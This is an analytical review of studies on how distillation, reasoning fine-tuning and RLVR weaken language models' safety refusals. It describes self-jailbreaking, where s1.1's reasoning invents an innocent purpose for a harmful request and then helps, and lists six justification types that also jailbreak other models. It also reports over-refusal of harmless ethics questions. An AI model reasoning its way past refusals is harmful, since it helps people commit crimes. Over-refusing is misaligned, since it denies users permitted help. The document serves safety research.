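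The phishing test gives some independent support. On a scale from 0 to 5 for social-engineering skill, the student averaged 1.96 and Llama 3.3 averaged 1.61. Most of the gain was in building rapport, which rose from 1.09 to 1.68. Llama 3.3 was also the grader, so if it was biased towards its own style, the true gap would be larger.

### All six students in Chinese

Zhang and colleagues tested every distilled model on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark with two kinds of task. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can identify risky content in five areas, such as discrimination and commercial violations. The other task consists of open questions on discrimination and on "violation of values", which includes violence and pornography. For these, the researchers counted refusals, harmful answers, and responsible answers that gave the user positive guidance.

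Each cell below gives the Instruct model's percentage, then the student's:

| Student | Risk identified | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
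| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues read this as a general decline in safety after distillation, and the averages for identifying risk, refusing and answering responsibly did all fall. But the average share of harmful answers, the measure closest to a harmful-response rate, also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. Refusing less often doesn't necessarily mean doing more harm, because more than a third of the distilled models' answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

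The 14B student did worst relative to its Instruct counterpart. It was 9.8 points worse at identifying risk and 13.2 points worse at answering responsibly, and the 7B student had the same 13.2-point gap. Both students started from base models, so these figures compare related models that were trained differently and don't show that distillation removed anything. The percentages are consistent with a set of 463 open questions. If that is the right size, the 14B student gave six harmful answers and the 32B student gave four, while their Instruct counterparts gave none. With numbers this small, the 32B result could easily be chance.

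The results are mixed for the 70B student, where a loss of safety is possible. It became worse at identifying risky content but gave about 16 harmful answers, compared with 32 for Llama 3.3. It refused more questions about values (81%, up from 72%) but fewer about discrimination (20%, down from 26%). Zhou and colleagues had found the same student less safe on most tests in English.

Language may explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had been trained on little Chinese before distillation, and that DeepSeek's data, which is mostly in Chinese and English, helped them understand the questions. If so, the Chinese scores reflect both better comprehension and any loss of refusals. Nobody has separated these effects, for instance by translating the same questions into English.

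Discrimination is the only area where all six students got worse at both identifying risk and refusing. The 7B student's accuracy there fell from 61.5% to 36.1%, the largest drop in any area, and the 70B student's fell from 76.5% to 62.2%. Among narrower categories, the biggest falls were in health discrimination for the two smallest students (44 points each) and in regional discrimination for the 14B and 32B students.

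This result seems to conflict with the 70B student's better score on hate and toxicity in AIR-Bench, but the student may have become worse at labelling discriminatory content without producing more of it. Its rate of harmful answers about discrimination in Chinese barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.0%. Orca 2 showed the reverse pattern. It labelled hateful statements better than LLaMA-2-Chat but produced more hateful content in conversation. A multiple-choice test of risk is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a model writes.

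### Retraining the students for safety

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all six distilled models, and the full R1, on about 50,000 examples of their own. Some were safety instructions on subjects such as discrimination and rights violations, and the rest were reasoning traces meant to preserve the models' reasoning ability. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without a reward model or reinforcement learning, and updated all of each model's weights.

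The averages for the six students improved on every measure:

| | Instruct models | Students | Retrained students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identified | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| Refused | 60.7% | 59.4% | 66.9% |
| Responsible | 55.6% | 50.7% | 65.9% |
| Harmful | 5.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The retrained students also did better than the Instruct models on all four averages. The paper's introduction reports an 18.39-point gain in refusals for the seven retrained models, but its table gives 60.54% before and 68.93% after, a gain of 8.39 points. The students' ability to identify risk improved most consistently in discrimination, where they had been weakest.

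Any loss in reasoning performance from safety tuning was modest. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the changes ranged from a 3.1-point loss for the Llama 8B student to a 1.1-point gain for the Qwen 14B student. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they ranged from a 1.8-point loss for the full R1 to a 5-point gain for the 14B student. Coding scores fell for every model, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. The smaller changes are hard to tell from noise without repeated training runs.

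These results are good evidence that SFT after distillation can make such models safer without RLHF, but how much safer is less certain. The new training data covered some of the same subjects as the benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of harm. The paper also doesn't test for over-refusal. The researchers released the retrained models openly, so others can run the missing tests.

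## s1.1: how reasoning training undoes refusals

Only one of DeepSeek's six students started from a model that could already refuse, and it was trained on a mixture of 800,000 examples, so it is hard to tell what weakened its refusals. s1.1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, is easier to study. It started from Qwen2.5-Instruct, an Alibaba chat model that refuses most harmful requests, and was trained on 1,000 harmless examples of mathematics, science and puzzles. The share of StrongREJECT's requests to which the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers rose from fewer than 5% before this training to about 80% after it.

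### Harmless fine-tuning in 2023

Researchers already knew that harmless training data could weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets that Fraser and colleagues later used. GPT-4 scored the answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for LLaMA-2-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly raised both models' rates somewhat less. In further runs on LLaMA-2-Chat, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful responses.

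Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier because the new data includes no examples of it. The other was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Every Alpaca example shows a model doing what the user asked, which works against a habit of refusing.

Forgetting became a common explanation, but others soon followed. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including that safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their original training on web text.

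s1.1 frequently notes in its reasoning traces that a request is illegal or dangerous, then answers it anyway. Forgetting alone would presumably make a fine-tuned model treat a harmful request like any other, so it is probably not the full explanation.

### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe for a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, dropped the badly formatted ones, and removed any that either of two Qwen2.5 chat models could solve. They then sampled from the rest across about 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. The largest groups in the final thousand are geometry (109 questions), number theory (98) and combinatorics (75), and smaller ones include biology, quantum theory and astronomy.

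Google's Gemini generated the reasoning traces used to train the first model, s1. A week after releasing it, the researchers replaced those traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 and called the retrained model s1.1. Only 63% of R1's answers were correct, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

Training takes five passes through the data, or 315 weight updates, which is much less than in the previous cases. For the 32-billion-parameter version of s1, it lasted 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Yet the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 solved 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for its starting model. The model card from simplescaling, the project's Hugging Face account, lists math and science scores but no safety tests.

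### From under 5% to about 80%

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, ran that missing test on nine reasoning models, including three sizes of s1.1, and on the models they came from. Each model answered StrongREJECT's 313 requests, and GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 (no useful help) to 5 (expert and very detailed help). Yong and Bach counted every answer above 1 as harmful, which is strict because a single non-trivial detail is enough for a 2.

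The starting models all had harmful-response rates below 5%, while the reasoning models' rates were between 60% and 95%. s1.1-7B's rate was 80.2%, or about 251 requests. Disguising the requests with known jailbreak techniques raised its rate only to between 85% and 92%, because so many plain requests already succeeded. Yong and Bach also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the s1 data, and its rate was 81.7%, so the result is not specific to Qwen.

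Some of the nine comparisons are less clean than others. Two involve DeepSeek's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students, which by DeepSeek's account started from base models and so had no safety tuning to lose. The low rates beside them probably come from the chat versions, although a base model that rambles unhelpfully would also score 1. A third model descends from another of DeepSeek's students. The s1.1 models avoid this problem because they really did start from Qwen2.5-Instruct. (Some of the other models learned to reason only by reinforcement learning, and their refusals weakened too.)

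Yong and Bach also limited each trace to 500 tokens in the safety tests. The s1 examples average about 4,700 tokens, so the limit may have stopped s1.1 long before it would have finished. With a higher limit, the model might have reconsidered and refused, or it might have found more reasons to comply. The reported rates cover only short traces and requests in English.

### How the model argues itself into answering

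In what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, a model's reasoning trace includes a justification for answering a harmful request, although the user has offered none. In one of their examples, a user asks for a plan to steal shoppers' card details. The reasoning trace from s1.1-7B describes this as a serious crime, then suggests that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the request didn't mention security work. The model then supplies a plan.

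The researchers sorted these justifications into six kinds:

- the user has good intentions
- the situation is hypothetical
- answering could do some good
- the act may be legal somewhere
- the purpose is educational
- the request is for fiction

In a hand-sorted sample of 100 traces, the first three were among the most common. All six resemble stories that people tell chatbots to get around their refusals. Some of s1.1-7B's justifications also work as jailbreaks on other models. When Yong and Bach added them to the original requests, the Qwen chat model that s1.1 started from and chat models from Google and Meta gave harmful answers more often.

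s1.1 did not copy these lines from its training data. Yong and Bach searched the thousand examples for typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none of them. What the data does contain is a great deal of rereading and reconsidering, since a trace on a hard mathematics problem often tries one interpretation of the question after another. A model that has learned to do this may look for another reading of a harmful request too, and the alternative reading of a crime is usually an innocent one. That is only a guess about where the habit comes from. Yong and Bach suggest tracing the behaviour back to particular training examples but didn't attempt it.

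Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The paper formally defines the rate as a share of all answers, and if the range uses that definition, the share among harmful answers is somewhat higher. The researchers used GPT-5 to detect self-jailbreaking and checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. About 94% of the traces it flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it caught 93% of those that did. On the paper's figures, at least 40% of each model's harmful answers came without a justification in the trace, and detection errors are therefore too small to explain why there were so many.

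### Knowing that a request is harmful

The main evidence against simple forgetting is that the reasoning models can still recognize harmful requests. Yong and Bach showed them the StrongREJECT requests again and asked whether each was safe or unsafe. s1.1, DeepSeek's Llama student and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace before helping.

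The labelling test included no harmless questions, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100%. The traces are better evidence because in them the model identified the danger unprompted.

Even taken at face value, the result rules out only that the model forgot how to recognise harm. The Orca 2 results suggested that recognising harm is separate from declining to help, so a model could still recognise harm after losing much of its ability to refuse. s1.1 must have kept some of that ability, because adding just 50 safety examples to its training data brought back most of the refusals.

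### Compliance and perceived harm as directions

To find out what changes inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach studied its activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for every token. Other researchers had found that some behavioural traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along such a direction strengthens or weakens the trait, depending on which way they are moved.

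Yong and Bach looked for one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. They took 100 questions from XSTest and ran each with opposing system messages. For compliance, one message told the model always to help and its opposite told it always to refuse. For perceived harm, the model had to classify each question, and the messages told it to call everything unsafe or everything safe. They discarded responses that disobeyed the message, averaged the activations over the rest, and subtracted one average from the other. At layer $\ell$, the direction $v_\ell$ and the score $s_\ell$ of an activation $h_\ell$ are

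$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{+} - \bar{h}_\ell^{-}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}.$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell^{+}$ is the average under the messages that call for the trait, and $\bar{h}_\ell^{-}$ is the average under the opposite messages. $V$ joins the directions from all layers, so dividing by its length puts every layer on the same scale. A high score means the activation points strongly along the direction. The researchers computed both directions in the Qwen starting model, which follows system messages better than s1.1 does, and used them to examine s1.1.

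The directions for compliance and perceived harm are nearly independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions would score 1). They also had different effects when Yong and Bach asked a model to classify a harmful request. Pushing the model's activations away from compliance made it decline the task, while pushing them away from perceived harm made it do the task and call the request safe.

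On the StrongREJECT requests, s1.1-7B scored much higher for compliance than Qwen, mainly in the later layers. Yong and Bach measured this at the last token of the request, so part of the change was in place before the model had written any of its trace, including any justifications.

The scores for perceived harm at that point are harder to interpret. The harmful requests seemed to register as safe in both s1.1 and Qwen when the researchers computed the direction from response tokens, but as clearly unsafe when they used prompt tokens, so the absolute scores mean little. Changes within a trace are more trustworthy, because both methods showed similar drops when a self-jailbreaking sentence appeared.

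### What a single sentence does

Yong and Bach tracked the scores for perceived harm and compliance through a 26-sentence trace that s1.1-7B generated in response to a request for help setting up an extremist website. An early part of the trace stated that promoting hate is illegal in many places. Later sentences suggested that the site might be a mock-up for teaching, or that the user might be curious, writing a story or studying extremism. Around these sentences, perceived harm tended to fall and compliance tended to rise. In the end, the model generated a warning that the site would be illegal and unethical, followed by instructions for a supposedly educational version.

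One trace could be a fluke, and the scores might have drifted anyway as the model got closer to answering. A second experiment, on 102 cases of self-jailbreaking that the researchers had annotated by hand, dealt with both problems. Whenever GPT-5 identified a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers stopped the trace, went back to the start of that sentence, and had the model write new versions until one contained no justification. Everything before the sentence stayed the same. They then compared how the original and the replacement changed the two scores:

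| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The scores therefore change because of the justification, not just because a sentence was added. All six kinds of justification lowered perceived harm and raised compliance. Assuming good intentions lowered perceived harm the most, while treating the situation as hypothetical raised compliance the most.

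However, this experiment measured only activations. Yong and Bach don't report how often the model refused when its trace continued from the regenerated sentence, which would have been the most direct test of whether the justification caused the harmful answer. It is also unsurprising that a sentence about an innocent researcher produced activations indicating less harm than the sentence it replaced.

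A steering test connects perceived harm to what the model does. Right after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the researchers began adding a multiple of the perceived-harm direction at every layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell.$$

The number $\alpha_\ell$ sets the steering strength at layer $\ell$. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harm, meaning an accurate outline with some specifics. Refusals became more common as steering strength increased, although the justification remained in the trace. Steering against the compliance direction had a similar effect. In another version, the researchers set the strength at each layer to reverse the drop they had measured there. In the extremist website case, the model then began to express concern about the user's plans and refused.

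This is good evidence that increasing perceived harm can restore refusals in s1.1. It is weaker evidence that the drop in perceived harm caused the failures to refuse, because strong enough steering might make a model refuse almost anything. Yong and Bach don't report steering the model on harmless questions, which would have tested for this.

### How much the reasoning trace explains

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently found the same behaviour but reported a much higher share. They attributed nearly 80% of the harmful answers they analysed to self-jailbreaking, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Most of the disagreement comes from their broader definition, which covers any case in which the model recognised a risk and later overrode it, even if it simply added a warning and answered. These warning cases made up more than half of their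 total for every model. Reinterpreting the request as innocent, which is closest to what Yong and Bach describe, accounts for 41% of R1's cases. That is about 38% of all its harmful answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. Mao and colleagues also used different prompts, drawn from WildJailbreak, which includes requests that users have already disguised.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) give a different account in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, and applied the classifier at every point in the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including students distilled from R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the trace, and fell sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Disabling a small set of attention heads (the parts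 of a model that carry information from one token to another) brought the harmful-response rate below 10%.

The two teams measured different things, so this may not conflict with a gradual loss of perceived harm. A model can perceive a request as less harmful and still be likely to refuse it. Yin and colleagues also rescaled traces to a common length, which could hide a dip lasting only a sentence or two. Their account might explain some of the harmful answers that contain no justification. Applying both measurements to the same s1.1 traces would help settle this.

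s1.1-7B's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, can lose its refusals without any reasoning traces, which is a harder problem for the self-jailbreaking account. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on only 100 Alpaca examples, which have short, ordinary answers. After about 25 updates, its harmful-response rate on a benchmark from Qi and colleagues rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, though the learning rate was five times that used for s1.

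Guo and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the ability to refuse intact. In the middle and later layers of a fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still grew, but the signal for compliance grew faster and overtook it. Making the answer begin with an apology cut one fine-tuned Llama model's harmful-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no change to its weights. According to Yong and Bach, awareness of harm distinguishes reasoning models from models that have merely forgotten their safety tuning. But Guo and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary fine-tuned models haven't simply forgotten theirs either.

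The content of the reasoning still seems to matter. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, and harmful answers rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points. In a control that used the same problems but had the models copy out earlier text instead of solving them, the rate fell by 0.05 points. Training on edited traces that took mental shortcuts, such as looking only for confirmation of a first guess, made all eight models more harmful, while edited traces of similar length without those shortcuts made five of the eight less harmful.

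Writing a reasoning trace can also weaken refusals, even when the weights stay the same. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched on and off, and it answered 23.1% of harmful requests harmfully with reasoning and 7.6% without. SafeChain, a 2025 study, also found that models are safer when made to skip their reasoning, and Yong and Bach point out that a model can't reason its way into a harmful answer if it writes no trace. Yan and colleagues also found evidence of forgetting. Neurons important for safety changed more than others during mathematics training, and the models in which safety and mathematics were most entangled at those neurons forgot more.

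The most likely explanation for s1.1 is that fine-tuning made the model more compliant before it wrote anything, as the scores at the end of the request show, and that its traces then gave it reasons to go ahead. How much each contributes is unknown, because neither Yong and Bach nor Zhou and colleagues had a comparison model trained on the same questions with short answers. If such a model also reached about 80%, the traces would be mostly a result of the lost refusals, not a cause.

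## Imitating a teacher compared with reinforcement learning on checked answers

s1.1 learned to solve harder problems, and it learned by copying text from DeepSeek-R1. Either could have weakened its refusals. If reasoning itself is the cause, any method of teaching a model to reason should do similar damage. If the copying is the cause, a model that learns from its own attempts should keep most of its refusals.

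Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can help separate the two, because the model learns from its own checked answers instead of a teacher's. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did much less harm than fine-tuning it on unfamiliar text, which gives some reason to expect RLVR to do less damage than imitating a teacher.

### Six models trained by RLVR and two by imitation

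In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), Cho, Song and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon Web Services compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models those models were built from. They used 1,418 prompts in five sets. The largest, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts on many kinds of harm. The others cover hate speech, physical danger, polarising topics such as immigration, and general harmful questions. A HarmBench classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, and a second model rated its harm from 0 to 4.

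Six of the models were trained with RLVR, five on mathematics and one on code. The other two, s1.1 and OpenThinker, were trained with SFT on reasoning traces. OpenThinker, from the OpenThoughts project, was trained on an early dataset of about 114,000 examples.

On average, SFT raised the harmful-response rate by 24.75 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by 3.2. The fairest comparison is among the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused most of these requests. The first five rows give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved:

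| Test | Starting model | RLVR | OpenThinker | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-BeaverTails (1,000 prompts) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Physical danger (100) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| General harmful questions (100) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |
| Polarising topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

OpenThinker trained on over a hundred times as many examples as s1.1 and became slightly better at mathematics, yet it gave just over half as many harmful answers on I-BeaverTails. It also stayed at about the starting model's level on hate speech and polarising topics. This comparison covers only two models, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that refusals weaken in proportion to how well a model reasons or how much text it copies. Cho and colleagues don't investigate why OpenThinker's training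 did less damage.

RLVR training barely improved the model's reasoning. The model solved only one more AIME problem out of 30 than before, and its MATH-500 score rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while s1.1 reached 91.6% and OpenThinker 93.2%. The paper's main text lists the training data as GSM8K, a set of school math problems, though an appendix names a harder set. The starting model could already solve 95.5% of the GSM8K test. The table therefore compares two models that changed a great deal with one that hardly changed, and a model that hardly changes will usually keep its refusals.

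### Did RLVR leave safety unchanged?

Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety. Their statistical test checked only whether harm had risen on average across the six models. The average had fallen, so the test found no sign of a rise, but some models can get worse even when the average improves.

The paper's rates for each prompt set make it possible to work out the change for each model separately. In the table below, each set counts in proportion to its number of prompts:

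| Starting model | Type | RLVR on | Change in harmful answers (points) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | Mathematics | +2.6 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Mathematics | −8.8 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Mathematics | −20.4 | 8.6 → 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | Code | +0.6 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chat | Mathematics | +2.3 | 10.0 → 16.7 |
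| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat | Mathematics | +4.0 | 13.3 → 16.7 |

The two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B account for the whole average fall. That base model never had safety tuning, and it gave harmful answers to 62.6% of I-BeaverTails prompts before any reinforcement learning. With a starting rate that high, a model could improve a lot without learning to refuse. In the run with the 20-point fall, the share of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails dropped to 38%, but the average harm score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. That looks more like answers becoming less clearly harmful than a large increase in refusals.

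There is also some doubt about which model that run started from. One table in the paper lists it under the 7B chat model. This is probably a mistake, because the run's GSM8K score of 66.2% is close to the mathematics model's 65.6% and far below the chat model's 91.4%. If the listing were correct, the average change for RLVR would be a rise of about 4 points instead of a fall of 3.2.

Only the three chat models can show whether RLVR preserves refusals, and all three became slightly more harmful. The increase was clearest for the 32B model on I-BeaverTails, where harmful answers rose from 99 to 157 out of 1,000. The paper gives standard errors of 0.9 and 1.2 points for those two rates, so the 5.8-point increase is almost four times its own standard error. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the 30 pairings of model and prompt set in the study. Average harm on the second scorer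 also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The rate barely changed on the other four sets, and there was only one training run, so it is hard to know whether another run would give the same result.

The chat models' average increase under RLVR was 2.3 points, less than a tenth of the increase under SFT. But the two chat models with published mathematics scores also improved little at mathematics. The 7B chat model solved a couple more AIME problems and lost a point each on GSM8K and MATH-500. The RLVR models that improved most at mathematics all started from base models.

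The prompts in these tests were unusual too, because they left out the normal chat formatting and started every answer with "Let's think step by step." Each model got the same format as its starting model, which keeps the comparisons fair. But Cho and colleagues found that changing the format changed the harm scores, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

### Why checked answers might spare refusals

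Cho and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why RLVR should leave safety alone. It sorts a model's possible answers to a prompt into kinds, such as refusals and step-by-step instructions. Each kind $r$ has a fixed average reward $g(r)$ and a fixed probability $s(r)$ of being safe. The training objective is the usual one, reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)$ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer of kind $r$, the best possible model under this objective has

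$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r')\, e^{g(r')/\beta}}.$$

In other words, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting change in the share of safe answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(s,\, e^{g/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{g/\beta}\right]}.$$

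If reward and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time. If complying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0, the new share of compliant answers is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.1\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9}.$$

The share is 23% with $\beta = 1$ and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If both kinds of answer earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the share stays at 10% for any $\beta$.

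Cho and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ for their 32B model and $\beta = 0.0001$ for their 7B models. At $\beta = 0.001$, a difference of 0.01 in average reward has the same effect as a difference of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. The drift penalty therefore gives almost no protection at the optimum, and the argument depends on reward and safety being independent.

When they aren't independent, the paper still gives an upper limit on the change in safety, based on how far the answer probabilities have moved. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, that limit is about 3, which rules nothing out because the share of safe answers can't change by more than 1.

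The theorem does not account for how training on a geometry problem can change the reply to a different prompt. It treats the best answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for both, and when SFT on mathematics weakens refusals, it does so through this kind of spillover. Independence seems plausible for harmful requests considered alone, because a request for a bomb recipe has no correct answer for a program to check, so every reply earns zero reward.

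RLVR could cause spillover of its own. On a mathematics problem, refusing never earns a reward and attempting an answer sometimes does, so training favours the attempt. A model might carry that habit over to harmful requests.

The theorem also describes the end point of training, but Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early. The small changes they measured may be due more to short training on the model's own text than to independence.

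### The same questions, with equal gains in reasoning

A better comparison would have both methods teach a model to reason equally well. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came close to this. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics questions in three ways. One version copied correct reasoning traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, another copied the larger model's answers with its reasoning switched off, and the third learned by RLVR. The table gives their scores on AIME 2024 and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions:

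| Version | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 69.2 |
| Copied reasoning traces | 52.0 | 42.3 |
| Copied answers without reasoning | 16.0 | 41.4 |
| RLVR | 55.7 | 70.0 |

The RLVR version learned slightly more mathematics than the version that copied traces, and it kept its ability to follow instructions. The version that copied only the answers learned hardly any mathematics, and its IFEval score fell as much as that of the version that copied traces. In this comparison, copying came with worse instruction following whether or not the model learned to reason.

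This is good evidence about instruction following but indirect evidence about refusals. Huan and colleagues don't report testing their models on harmful requests, and they started from a base model, which had no safety tuning to lose. Repeating the experiment from a chat model and adding StrongREJECT would give much more direct evidence.

Their analysis of the outputs suggests why copying traces through SFT does more damage than RLVR. On mathematics problems, RLVR mainly changed how the model ranked words that connect steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So". SFT changed the ranking of many more words, including ones irrelevant to the task. SFT also moved the model's output probabilities further from the starting model's, both on reasoning tasks and on others. The difference in activations was less consistent. On tasks that need no reasoning, activations moved almost as far from the starting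 model's under RLVR (36.9 units) as under SFT (38.2 units).

### Two unsafe models trained by reinforcement learning

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in UniReason, the RLVR model from Huan and colleagues' experiment, and in Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. They describe both models as trained only by reinforcement learning. Both gave harmful answers far more often than the chat models listed beside them. This doesn't directly contradict Cho and colleagues, because neither model started from the chat model it was compared with.

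Yong and Bach list UniReason's starting model only as Qwen3, but Huan and colleagues report that it was Qwen3-14B-Base. UniReason therefore never had the chat version's refusals, so its high rate can't show that reinforcement learning removed them.

Yong and Bach list Nemotron's starting model as Qwen2.5-Instruct, but they note in a footnote that Nvidia trained it from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. DeepSeek says it trained that model from a base model, so Nemotron went from base model to distillation to reinforcement learning, and neither source mentions a dedicated safety stage. Reinforcement learning may have weakened any refusals Nemotron had learned from R1's data, but checking that would require a StrongREJECT score for DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, which Yong and Bach didn't test.

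The two models do show that RLVR on mathematics or code can leave an unsafe model unsafe. (A developer can add a safety reward, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning of that kind improved both safety and reasoning.)

A model can learn to self-jailbreak without training on a teacher's traces. UniReason had no such training, yet in one of Yong and Bach's examples its trace supplies an innocent purpose for a harmful request, much as s1.1's traces do. The habit may have come from the base model's original training text, or it may emerge when a model practises reconsidering its work.

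### A wider audit

A broader study from June 2026, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues), seemed to favour distillation over reinforcement learning on at least one measure. It compared reasoning models, grouped as SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning, with chat models of the same size on safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, privacy and questions about recent events.

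The names of the groups are misleading. The SFT group consists of s1.1 models and the distillation group consists of DeepSeek's students, but both learned by SFT on R1's traces. They differ mainly in the amount of data and in their starting models. The table below gives average percentages for each group under its actual name:

| Measure | Chat models | s1.1 | DeepSeek's students | Reinforcement learning |
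|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Stereotyping | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Refusing harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 | 15.8 |

For toxicity, each model had to continue an offensive sentence, and an automatic scorer rated the result. For stereotyping, the model had to agree or disagree with prejudiced statements. For ethics, it had to read a short description of a situation and judge whether someone had acted wrongly.

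DeepSeek's students stayed closest to the chat models on average toxicity, but individual students varied. Toxicity fell by 17 points for the Qwen 7B student and by 5 for the 14B, and it rose by about 11 points for both the Qwen 1.5B and the Llama 8B. The students' higher stereotyping average comes almost entirely from the 1.5B, which agreed with or repeated stereotypes in 39% of its answers, compared with 2% or less for each of the other three. But all four did worse than their chat counterparts when the system message encouraged offensive answers without naming a group.

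Over-refusal rose by 16 to 50 points in all four students. Some of these refusals may have been failures to give a verdict in the right form rather than caution. The smallest s1.1 model was counted as refusing every ethics question, but it refused none when the prompt included five worked examples. The 7B s1.1 model doesn't fit this explanation, since its refusal rate rose from 72% to 81% with the examples.

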